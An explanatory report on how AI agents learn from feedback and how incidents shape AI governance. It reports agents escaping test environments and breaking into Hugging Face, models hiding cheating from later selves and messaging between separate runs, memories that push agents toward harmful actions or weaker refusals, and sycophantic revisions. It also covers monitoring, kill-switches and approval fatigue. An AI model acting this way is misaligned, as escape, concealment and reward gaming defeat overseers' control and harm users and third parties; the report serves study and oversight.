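The judge read the customer's thanks correctly, but the customer was mistaken. Across the runs, 80% of the conversations the judge accepted as lessons were failures. Over 30 days, the share of exam tasks completed by a model with 1.7 billion weights fell from 23% to 4%. Part of this fall may have another cause, because models taught by the oracle also got worse, dropping from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of the oracle's lessons came from airline tasks, and its models seem to have lost skill on other tasks. The contrast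 was clear on the airline tasks alone, where the oracle's models finished at 35% and the models that learned from thanks finished at 2%.

Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, the share of failures among a model's lessons correlated at −0.81 with its final score. This is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces almost nothing but failures to learn from. The first night is a fairer test, since all the models started at about the same level. In seven of 20 runs with the separate judge, the model learned from a failure that night, and six of those runs ended with scores between 0 and 3. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and the model in that run had never accepted a lesson.

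These models were very small, and all the users were simulated. Kongsilp wrote the rules for the shop's users, and the instructions for the improved judge included an example very similar to the give-up that had fooled the earlier judge. In the shop, the models mostly learned to complete a purchase, so a subtler skill might not collapse as suddenly. A larger model might also judge its own work better. But reading reactions more accurately would not solve the problem in the customer-service test, because customers can't react to what they don't know.

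### Selection that nobody planned

Users can influence the next model even if its developer never collects their reactions. People post chatbot answers that they like and keep code that works, and later models train on text from the web. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, simulated this selection with puzzles such as rearranging stacks of blocks. Qwen3-4B attempted 1,000 puzzles of each of three kinds, and a program kept the valid solutions. Each new generation of the model trained on the valid solutions from all previous generations. After five generations, the model solved about three times as many puzzles of two kinds and five times as many of the third. Every generation attempted the same puzzles, but later ones also found much longer solutions than the original model had.

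Corrêa and colleagues prove that training only on selected outputs is a form of reinforcement learning. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusts the weights to make each output more likely, in proportion to its reward. If selected outputs get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, the rejected ones have no effect, and the algorithm becomes ordinary training on the selected ones. The public's choices therefore act as a reward that nobody specified, which could work against a developer's safety training.

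The program that checked the puzzles accepted only valid solutions, but someone who shares a chatbot's explanation of a refund policy usually hasn't checked it. Selecting the explanations people share may therefore favour whatever sounds right, as happened when Kongsilp's agents learned from customers who couldn't see the database.

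## Can a model improve by reading lessons from its past runs?

A developer can leave a model's weights unchanged and have the agent write lessons for itself, instead of training the model on users' reactions. After each run, the agent receives a verdict, writes a short lesson and stores it. When a similar task comes up, the agent gets the lesson in its prompt.

### From retries to a store of lessons

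*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this approach. One of its tests used 134 household tasks in a text game, such as finding a spatula in a drawer. If the agent got stuck repeating an action or took more than 30 actions, it wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong, then retried the task with its last three reflections in the prompt. After 12 rounds it had completed 130 of the tasks, while an agent that retried without reflections stopped improving after about six rounds.

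*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) carries lessons from one task to another. A model reviewer decides whether a run succeeded, and the agent then writes lessons from it, using different instructions for successes and failures. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and some advice. For a new task, the software looks up the most similar past tasks and adds their lessons to the prompt.

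On 684 web-browsing tasks from the WebArena benchmark, this raised the success rates of three models by 8.3, 7.2 and 4.6 percentage points. On the shopping tasks, lessons from successes alone gave a success rate of 46.5%, and adding lessons from failures raised it to 49.7%. The reviewer's verdicts on the shopping tasks were right only 72.7% of the time, but simulated reviewers with accuracies between 70% and 90% all led to similar results.

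### A one-bit verdict against a correction

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested how much the type of feedback matters on 97 simulated bank customer-service tasks. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to search about 700 policy documents and make the right changes to the bank's database. A program checks the database at the end.

Each agent attempted all 97 tasks four times, finishing each round before starting the next. One agent had no memory. After each conversation, a second agent learned only whether it had succeeded. After a success it stored a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". After a failure it could store only a warning against what it had done, because it didn't know the right action. A third agent also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure and turned it into a rule.

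| Model | Feedback stored in memory | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Verdict only | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Verdict and correction | 17.0% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Verdict and correction | 39.7% | 62 |

For Mistral Large, the verdict alone multiplied the success rate by 1.6 and corrections multiplied it by 2.6. Of the 84 tasks the model never solved without memory, it solved 22 at least once with corrections and 5 with only the verdict. A verdict rules out one course of action but leaves the agent to find a better one. If the refund agent learns only that its refusal was wrong, it still has to work out whether to pay in full, pay in part or pass the case to an employee.

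However, lessons from verdicts were more dependable. After solving a task, the agent solved it again in the next round 88% of the time with lessons from verdicts, 65% with lessons from corrections, and 61% without memory. Part of the difference may arise because corrections helped the agent solve harder tasks, which it was more likely to fail the next time.

The lessons also helped a different model. Tablan and colleagues froze the two stores built from corrections and gave each model the other's. Mistral Large's success rate rose to 28.9%, compared with 17.0% with its own lessons. Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with lessons from Mistral Large, the weaker model. Each model had solved some tasks while building its store that the other had never solved without memory. Given that store, the other model succeeded in about 31% of attempts at these tasks for one model and 32% for the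 other. Claude's store helped more because it covered 49 such tasks, while Mistral's covered 7.

### Do the lessons help with new tasks?

One objection is that the memory only stores answers to tasks that the agent will see again. Tablan and colleagues rightly reply that the agent still has to recognise when a rule applies, because the simulated customer behaves differently each time. They also argue that lessons which help another model must contain general knowledge, but this argument is weak. After a failure, the agent had to copy the correct tool names and values into the rule word for word, and the software rejected the rule if any were missing. A stored answer like this would help any model that recognised the situation.

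The first round is a better test of whether the lessons apply generally. Late in that round, the memory already held lessons from most of the other tasks, so useful general lessons should have raised the success rate. Mistral Large solved 6 first-round tasks without memory, 5 with verdicts and 9 with corrections. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 22 without memory and 26 with corrections. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that an agent can learn to handle recurring cases, but it shows little benefit for unfamiliar ones. The researchers ran each condition only once, and they work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested.

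Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, retested ReasoningBank on web tasks that each appear once per run. With the newer model GPT-5-mini, the agent succeeded in 54.8% of WebArena tasks without lessons and 56.3% with them, a gain that could easily be due to chance. The benchmark's standard order happens to run from easy tasks to hard ones. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, the agent did 4.5 percentage points worse with lessons than without.

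Ye and colleagues gave the agent the benchmark's own score after every task, so wrong verdicts from a model reviewer can't explain the lost performance. Performance fell partly because some lessons gave advice the agent couldn't follow, such as fetching data through a programming interface when it could only use a browser. Adding the scoring criteria, a record of failed clicks and a list of unavailable methods to the agent's prompt for writing lessons recovered 31% of the lost performance.

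In 17 of 24 comparisons, results also varied more between identical runs when the agent had a memory. A chance difference early in a run can change which lessons the agent stores, and those lessons then affect every later task. A bank that sees an improvement in one trial of such a memory should therefore repeat the trial with the cases in a different order.

### When the verdict rewards the wrong thing

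Tablan and colleagues' agents received perfect feedback, whereas a bank might have only its customers' ratings. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory linked high scores with actions that harmed the user or the company. In one example, past refunds had earned good ratings, so the agent offered a refund to a customer who hadn't asked for one. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the harmful action in more than 60% of cases. The researchers designed the memories to encourage that choice, so the figure doesn't show how often models would make it in practice.

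In a second experiment, a coding agent wrote its own lessons by storing the strategies it had used in three rounds of software repairs. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the repairs, but only 54.4% with the stored strategies in its prompt, although its weights had not changed.

### How luck gets into a lesson

An accurate verdict can still produce a bad lesson, because a sound decision can fail by chance. A model that shows outcome bias when it writes the lesson will pass the error on to later runs. Nakayashiki (2026) measured this in *Lessons from Luck*, using 256 invented tasks, 11 models and a design registered before the main experiment.

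Each task, such as exporting sales records, offered a choice of two tools. In a log of several hundred past runs, one tool worked 80 to 93% of the time and the other 50 to 70%. Nakayashiki wrote a script of a previous run in which the agent chose either the better or the worse tool, and assigned the run either a success or a brief, uninformative error. The outcome therefore contained no information about whether the choice had been good.

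A model read this run and wrote a lesson, using slightly modified instructions from ReasoningBank. A fresh copy of the same model then chose a tool for the next run. It saw the full log, the result of the previous run and one item from memory, which was either the lesson or an irrelevant fact. After the better tool failed, the models picked the worse one 11.6% of the time with the lesson and 0.4% of the time with the irrelevant fact.

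A model might switch tools simply because it sees that the last run failed, even without a lesson. Nakayashiki removed this effect by comparing the change from success to failure with and without the lesson:

effect of the lesson = (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

The 0.1% figures are how often models chose the worse tool after the better one had succeeded. The lesson alone didn't have this effect. When the prompt included the lesson written after a failure but reported that the previous run had succeeded, the models chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time.

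Some of the switching was not clearly a mistake. The effect was 4.2 points in the half of the tasks where the log stated that failures were independent, one-off events. It was 18.1 points in the other half, where a model could reasonably have suspected that the better tool was now broken.

The example lessons suggest how the error happens. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that after a failure the agent should immediately try the other backup tool in the same run. The advice was sensible, but the next copy applied it to a new run and started with the worse tool. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote in one lesson that "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised keeping the better tool.

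### Asking for a judgement of the decision

Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. One added a note telling the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if it wasn't. The other used the same instructions after both successes and failures, and invited the model to say so if nothing needed to change. The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one. It lists the six models with the clearest effect, and the last row is the average for all eleven.

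| Model | Ordinary lesson | Lesson with the note | Same instructions for both outcomes | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| All eleven models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

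Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after such a failure, with either kind of lesson or with the irrelevant fact. The note helped some of the other models a great deal and others hardly at all, so a bank would have to test it on the model it uses. ReasoningBank's instructions for failures are to explain why the run failed and how to prevent that next time, which implies that something was wrong. This may be why using the same instructions for successes and failures helped more, though the option to change nothing may also have contributed.

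Every failure in the experiment happened by chance, so the results don't show whether these changes would also stop an agent from noticing a tool that had really broken. The experiment also covers one lesson and one choice at a time, whereas a real memory may hold hundreds of lessons.

When the worse tool succeeded by luck, the lesson had almost no effect. The models chose that tool again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% of the time with the irrelevant fact, but they could see in the log that it was unreliable. Ye and colleagues' web agent had no such log. When a map site failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated a travel distance with a formula for the shortest path over the Earth's surface. The estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, so the agent stored the method and used it more and more in later tasks.

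### One failure of a 95% reliable tool

Suppose the bank's agent can look up subscriptions with tool A, which works 95% of the time, or tool B, which works 80% of the time. Tool A fails once, and the agent stores the lesson "use tool B". Over the next 100 disputes, an average of 20 lookups would fail instead of 5.

This mistake is likely if one failure is enough to trigger a rule. The chance that tool A fails at least once in 14 lookups is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. Once the agent stops using tool A, it never sees the tool work again, so it has no new evidence to correct the rule.

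The bank can avoid this by pooling runs before anyone writes a rule. Suppose it waits for 20 results from each tool and switches only if tool B has failed less often. The chance that tool A fails more often over those runs is about 4%, and with 50 results from each tool it is below 1%. Trying tool B 20 times causes about three extra failures. If the bank already has a log, it doesn't need the trial. With 228 successes in 240 runs, one more failure lowers tool A's success rate only from 95.0% to 94.6%.

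Pooling over a long period can hide a real breakdown, however. Suppose there is a 1% chance that tool A has just stopped working altogether. After one failure, this rises to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

Tool A's chance of working next time is then 0.83 × 0.95, or about 79%, almost the same as tool B's. It would be reasonable to use tool B for the next lookup, but not to abandon tool A for good. After two failures in a row, the chance of a breakdown is about 80%, so a better lesson would be "if tool A fails twice in a row, use tool B and try tool A again tomorrow".

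### Comparing several runs before storing a lesson

*Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested a form of pooling on lessons in which an agent treats a mistake as correct. In the paper's example, an agent tries to pay for a changed booking with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. It then stores a lesson to retry the steps in a different order. An agent that sees only its own failed run has little to compare it with.

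In the researchers' own method, two models each attempt a task twice. A third model compares the four runs and proposes lessons, and the system stores a lesson only if the first two models both approve it. The table compares this method with simpler ones. People checked whether lessons from a set of retail tasks endorsed mistakes, while the success rates are averages over airline, retail and telecom tasks.

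| How the agent got its lessons | Lessons that endorse a mistake | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons | – | 76.4% |
| Reflection on one run | 22% | 77.7% |
| ReasoningBank, one run | 16% | 79.0% |
| ReasoningBank, four runs compared | 11% | 82.3% |
| Four runs by two models, with review | 5% | 86.6% |

Comparing four runs helped even when one model did all the work. The two reviewers further improved the store of lessons by rejecting 88% of the incorrect ones, but they also rejected 18% of the correct ones. The success rates come from the same tasks that produced the lessons, so they may overstate the benefit for new tasks. The study also counted mistaken actions but not sound decisions that failed by chance. Comparing runs should help identify those decisions too, because the model writing the lesson can see whether an action that failed in one run succeeded in the others.

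### Recording the reasons before the result

When a case is too rare for pooling, the agent can still record its reasons before it learns the result, so that the lesson doesn't depend on an explanation made up afterwards. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested a similar idea with complaints from simulated users. Five Gemini models had finished reports or calculations, 75 of them correct and 25 flawed. When a user wrongly complained about correct work, the models spoiled it in 54.7% of cases.

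Bui then had the models list their main claims, the checks behind them and their confidence in each, and follow a rule for when to revise. Models that wrote the list before reading the complaint spoiled 12.0% of the correct work, compared with 45.3% when they wrote it afterwards. When the complaints were valid, models that wrote the list first still fixed 23 of the 25 flawed pieces, compared with 24 without the method.

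Bui did not test lesson memories, but when an agent records its reasons matters for them too. Before each lookup, the refund agent could record that it chose tool A because that tool fails only 5% of the time. If the lookup then failed, the agent would have that reason available when it wrote its lesson. Such records can also contain errors. In long coding sessions, Bui's agents sometimes copied a user's mistaken complaint into a later list as if they had checked it themselves.

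## Do reviews and incidents change how AI systems are deployed and governed?

A review can also lead a company to change its rules instead of its model, such as rules on when it may train a model, who may use it and what outsiders are told. OpenAI made small changes of this kind when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o and promised new release tests. It changed its rules much more extensively in 2026, after models it was testing got onto the internet without permission.

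### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California sued OpenAI in November, and according to its Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

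In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced more secure research environments and wider monitoring of its models' written reasoning. By early September, the company was monitoring the full transcripts of Astra, its most capable new model. Lehane (2026), writing on the company's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, explains that Astra also had to pass tests of its behaviour before more employees could use it.

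These measures did not prevent another escape. In September, a research model used a mistake in the set-up of its environment to get some access to the internet, and OpenAI's monitors detected it. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September until 1 October while it investigated and closed the gap.

OpenAI described its new rules in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which EconoTimes summarises in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The company now trains its models without live internet access and has teams of models try to break out of their environments. If a research model reaches the internet, the monitoring system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and output from the most capable research models also stops if that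 system fails.

A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before employees can use it outside the research environment, and another before public release. OpenAI held back at least one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's standards.

OpenAI also wants past incidents to affect whether training continues. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documents before any of the company's most advanced reinforcement learning runs may continue. One of the three parts of its guidelines covers investigations of incidents in which models misbehaved. For now, OpenAI only aspires to make these documents safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power.

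### Did the new rules reduce harm?

The best sign of improvement is that OpenAI's own monitors noticed the September escape, in which the model gained only limited access, whereas the company learned of the July incident from the victim. But the two incidents had different causes, and a model that uses a configuration error may be easier to spot than a coordinated attack.

The 35-second limit is also easy to overrate, because it starts only when a person or an automated system orders a halt. In July, OpenAI apparently went days without knowing there was anything to stop, so the time from a breach to the order would be more informative. OpenAI does not claim that a model can never break out of the new environments.

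Serious incidents are rare, so a period without one after a reform is weak evidence that the reform worked. If incidents occur at random, about once every three months on average, the chance of a quarter without one is e⁻¹, or 37%, even if the new rules have no effect. The chance of nine months without one is about 5%. Companies also tend to change their rules after an unusually bad period, and the next period will usually be better whatever they do.

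The number of reported incidents can rise even when fewer incidents occur. If a company has 40 incidents a year and detects 20% of them, it counts 8. If new rules halve the number of incidents to 20 and better monitoring catches 60% of them, it counts 12.

The company could correct for this by planting harmless test breaches to see how many its monitors catch. If the monitors catch 60 out of 100, the 12 detected incidents suggest a true total of about 12/0.6 = 20. But if real breaches are harder to spot than planted ones and the monitors catch only 30% of them, the true total is still 40, so the rules haven't reduced breaches. OpenAI's teams of models that try to escape could provide similar evidence if OpenAI published how often they succeed.

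### Who learns about the incidents?

In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, some of them almost a year old. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that uploaded files to public websites without asking, used an internal software store to pass messages between supposedly separate training runs, and left instructions telling their later selves to hide that they had cheated.

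The company announced a disclosure procedure at the same time. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and the safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which generally involve other organisations, are often the ones outsiders most need to hear about, but they take longer and have no fixed deadline. OpenAI may issue an early notice for these.

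California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies*. No court has tested the claim yet.

The lawsuit is a retrospective review, and it risks hindsight bias. The complaint calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable", a judgment that is easier to make after the attack. Its stronger argument is that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. If the state can show what those signs were and who could have seen them, a court can judge the company on the information available at the time.

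The parties also disagree about the cause, which affects what OpenAI should fix. Many security experts told reporters that basic controls could have prevented incidents like these. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed a combination of missing controls and models that had improved faster than the company expected. OpenAI can add the missing controls, but if it keeps underestimating its next model, it will also need wider safety margins.

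### When outsiders review a company's claims

A company can also be wrong about its own risks, so some reviews judge the company's reasoning instead of a model's behaviour. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it assesses how dangerous its models are. One section covers the risk that models automate research and development, including AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, has reviewed two versions of this section.

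Anthropic's February 2026 report put this risk at "very low". METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it, relying mainly on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. The report's evidence included a survey of Anthropic's staff, which METR criticised for its small sample and wording. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had therefore reached a sound conclusion on poor evidence, much as a poor decision can turn out well. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report and published a second version of its review that took the expected changes into account.

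The August report raised a different problem. Its public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

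The public sentence may have been accurate but still misleading. If the best estimate is 1.97 and errors are equally likely in both directions, the true figure has almost an even chance of being above 2. Although Anthropic thought the estimate was probably too high, readers still needed to know how close it was to 2.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

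On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) updated the estimate. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main public evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmarks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

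Because the range is so wide, it matters who decides whether a company has crossed a threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

METR's readers can't check much of its reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to say where the redactions mattered, and warned that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Anthropic had even more control over an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on the company's internal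 report and which Anthropic could have vetoed. Anthropic didn't block or redact it, but a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish might soften a criticism in advance.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic also raised an earlier risk rating for chemical and biological weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. These are automatic filters that screen for dangerous material. During those months, a reader who checked only which safeguards Anthropic said it had would have missed the gap.

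### Legal duties after release

So far these examples have depended largely on what companies chose to do, but the law increasingly requires companies to monitor their systems and report harm.

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, investigate them and take corrective action. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide an incident's cause.

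The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and the member states have since backed a delay to 2 December 2027 for most of the uses listed in the Act, including judging people's creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The two articles cover only high-risk systems, so they have little to apply to before then. On this timetable, the articles would cover a European bank's loan model from December 2027 but might never cover its refund agent.

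Since August 2025, EU rules have separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, and the biggest companies must also send regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, explains how the company's practices fit the California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It acknowledges that it may define catastrophic risk differently from OpenAI's older safety policy, which the company has kept.

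Medical devices have had such rules for much longer, and those rules also apply to devices that use AI. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the regulator to approve a plan for future changes to a device's model, including how it will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again each time, which makes it easier to act on monitoring results.

| Rule | Usual deadline for reporting | Urgent cases |
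|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 73 | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU medical-device rules | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 2 days for a serious threat to public health |
| US medical-device rules | 30 days | 5 working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent substantial harm |

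These deadlines generally start when the company learns of the incident, so a company that doesn't notice an incident can't miss the deadline. A reporting duty without a monitoring duty therefore gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. Article 72 helps to close this loophole by requiring monitoring of high-risk systems.

The definitions in SB 53 also leave gaps. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls may also count, but only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company that injures nobody could fall outside both categories. California sued OpenAI under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

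Lehane supports a further duty to notify any organisation whose protected systems a model breaks into during development or testing. This would help victims who don't know about an attack, though it would not have helped Hugging Face, which noticed first.

Companies may also lack reliable ways to do the monitoring that the law requires. A provider could follow its written plan exactly and still miss harm because of the gaps that Rao and colleagues found, such as correct answers that arrive late or never. Incident reports also leave out harm that nobody notices or connects with the AI system, such as when someone never claims a benefit because of a chatbot's mistake.

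### What trials with doctors show

Nobody has run a controlled trial of whether incident reviews make AI companies safer. The best-measured human parallel is "audit and feedback" in medicine, where somebody compares health professionals' work with a standard and shows them the results. *Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, 2025) reviews 292 studies of this practice. It is the latest edition of a review for Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical studies.

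In 177 of these studies, researchers compared professionals who received feedback with a control group on yes-or-no measures, such as whether a doctor prescribed the recommended drug. The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points, which would raise the share of cases in which doctors followed a guideline from 70% to 72.7%. The middle half of the results ranged from no improvement to 8.6 points. An average that gave larger studies more weight was 6.2 points.

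Feedback tended to help more when initial performance was poor. It also worked better when it covered an individual's own work instead of a team's, compared that work with the best performers or a set target, and came with help making a plan. Having a local colleague champion the change also helped. Most of these findings come from comparing different trials, so other differences between the trials may explain some of them. Repeated feedback was associated with smaller gains, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

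An AI developer can change an instruction once and affect every copy of a model, whereas a hospital relies on each doctor to remember the advice and change a habit. A good fix could therefore have a much larger effect than 2.7 points, and a bad one could do equally widespread damage.

The medical results apply more directly to the people who run AI companies. A METR review gives feedback to managers, who may ignore it as easily as doctors do. METR's most useful criticisms were specific enough to act on, such as the one about the miscounted survey answer. But managers can't yet compare their record with the best in the industry, because companies count incidents differently. OpenAI says it wants to develop common disclosure criteria with other developers and regulators, which would make such comparisons possible.

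The trials also mainly measured what professionals did, not whether patients became healthier. AI companies publish even less direct evidence. A new rule shows that a review affected the company, and a log can show that staff followed the rule, but only a fall in wrong decisions or break-ins would show that the rule reduced harm.

The bank could measure this directly. If a review leads it to require an employee's approval for large refusals, it could apply the rule to a random half of these disputes for three months, then ask merchants about a sample from each half. If 5% of refusals are wrong without the rule and 3% with it, the bank would need to check about 1,500 refusals in each half to have a good chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI can't wait for enough real escapes to make such a comparison, but it could have its teams of models attack the old and new environments equally often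 and compare how many get out.

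## When does review afterwards work better than a check beforehand?

If the bank reviews its agent's work only afterwards, some customers suffer the errors it learns from. A check beforehand can spare those customers, but the bank has to run it on every action, and most actions are fine. The better choice depends mainly on how much harm an error does, whether anyone can undo it, how common errors are and whether they share a cause.

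### What each one costs

Suppose the bank's agents take 100,000 actions a day and 100 of these are errors. A model reviewer can check an action for $0.10 and catches 80% of errors. Checking every action beforehand costs $10,000 a day and prevents 80 errors, or $125 per error prevented. If an error costs $50 on average, all 100 errors cost $5,000 a day, which is less than the check. If an error costs $50,000 on average, the check prevents $4 million of harm a day.

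The bank could instead run the same reviewer on a random 5% of actions after they happen. For $500 a day, it would find about four of the five errors in the sample. These errors may reveal a shared cause. If 60 of the 100 daily errors came from one badly worded instruction, the bank could prevent them by correcting it.

| Method | Daily cost if an error costs $50 | Daily cost if an error costs $50,000 |
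|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Check everything beforehand | $11,000 | $1,010,000 |
| Review 5% afterwards, before the correction | $5,500 | $5,000,500 |
| Review 5% afterwards, after the correction | $2,500 | $2,000,500 |
| Both, after the correction | $10,900 | $410,500 |

When errors cost the bank little, reviewing a sample of decisions afterwards is better than checking them beforehand, as long as the review leads to a correction. When errors are expensive, the bank should do both.

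The table leaves out the harm done before the bank finds the fault. Each error has a 0.05 × 0.80 = 4% chance of being sampled and noticed, so a fault causes 25 errors on average by the time the reviewer notices one. This average is the same for common and rare faults. A fault that causes 60 errors a day is found after about ten hours, and one that causes a single error a month is found after about two years. The 25 errors cost $1,250 if each costs $50 and $1.25 million if each costs $50,000.

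A bigger sample shortens the wait. Reviewing every action afterwards would reduce the average to 1.25 errors, but it would take as much work as checking every action beforehand. Its remaining advantage would be that it would not delay customers.

Discovering an error late is more useful if the bank can still undo it. Once the bank knows about the bad instruction, it can search its records for other customers who were refused under it and pay them too. But it can't take back an email that sent someone's account details to a stranger.

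The bank can also check only the riskiest actions. If 5,000 of the 100,000 actions contain 60 of the errors, checking those 5,000 actions costs $500 and prevents 48 errors, or about $10 per error prevented. This is worthwhile even when an error costs $50.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar division of actions in the company's coding agent. The agent can read files without a check. It can also edit files inside the user's project without one, because the user can review those edits later with version control, which keeps earlier versions. An automatic classifier checks riskier actions, such as most system commands and web requests, before they run.

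### Regulation and liability

Governments face the same choice. They can make companies meet safety rules in advance, or make them pay afterwards for any harm they cause. The economist Steven Shavell compared these approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability comes after the harm, but it can still prevent accidents, because a company that expects to pay has a reason to be careful.

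Shavell compares liability with regulation on four points. Liability has the advantage when companies understand their own risks better than a regulator does, as the bank probably does with its agent. It also tends to be cheaper to administer, since courts deal only with cases where somebody was harmed. Regulation has the advantage when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause or would probably escape a lawsuit.

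For example, suppose a startup with $10 million in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but the startup can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is $100,000. It would have no financial reason to spend $1 million on a precaution that removed the risk, even though it would prevent $10 million in expected harm. Similarly, if only one victim in five discovers the harm and sues, the company can expect to pay for about a fifth of it.

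These conditions also apply fairly well to AI systems. Reviewing afterwards works well for harms that the bank can afford and is likely to notice, but badly for catastrophic harms and those that nobody traces back to the agent. But liability works through the threat of having to pay, whereas a review prevents nothing until somebody corrects the fault.

In a companion paper from the same year, Shavell showed that using both rules and liability is often best. The rules can then be less strict than they would need to be on their own, because liability gives the more dangerous companies a reason to do more than the rules require.

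### People who approve almost everything

If employees took 30 seconds to approve each of the bank's 100,000 daily actions, they would need 833 hours a day. They might also stop paying attention, which researchers call approval fatigue.

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic at first reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users rejected 39% of plans for a whole task.

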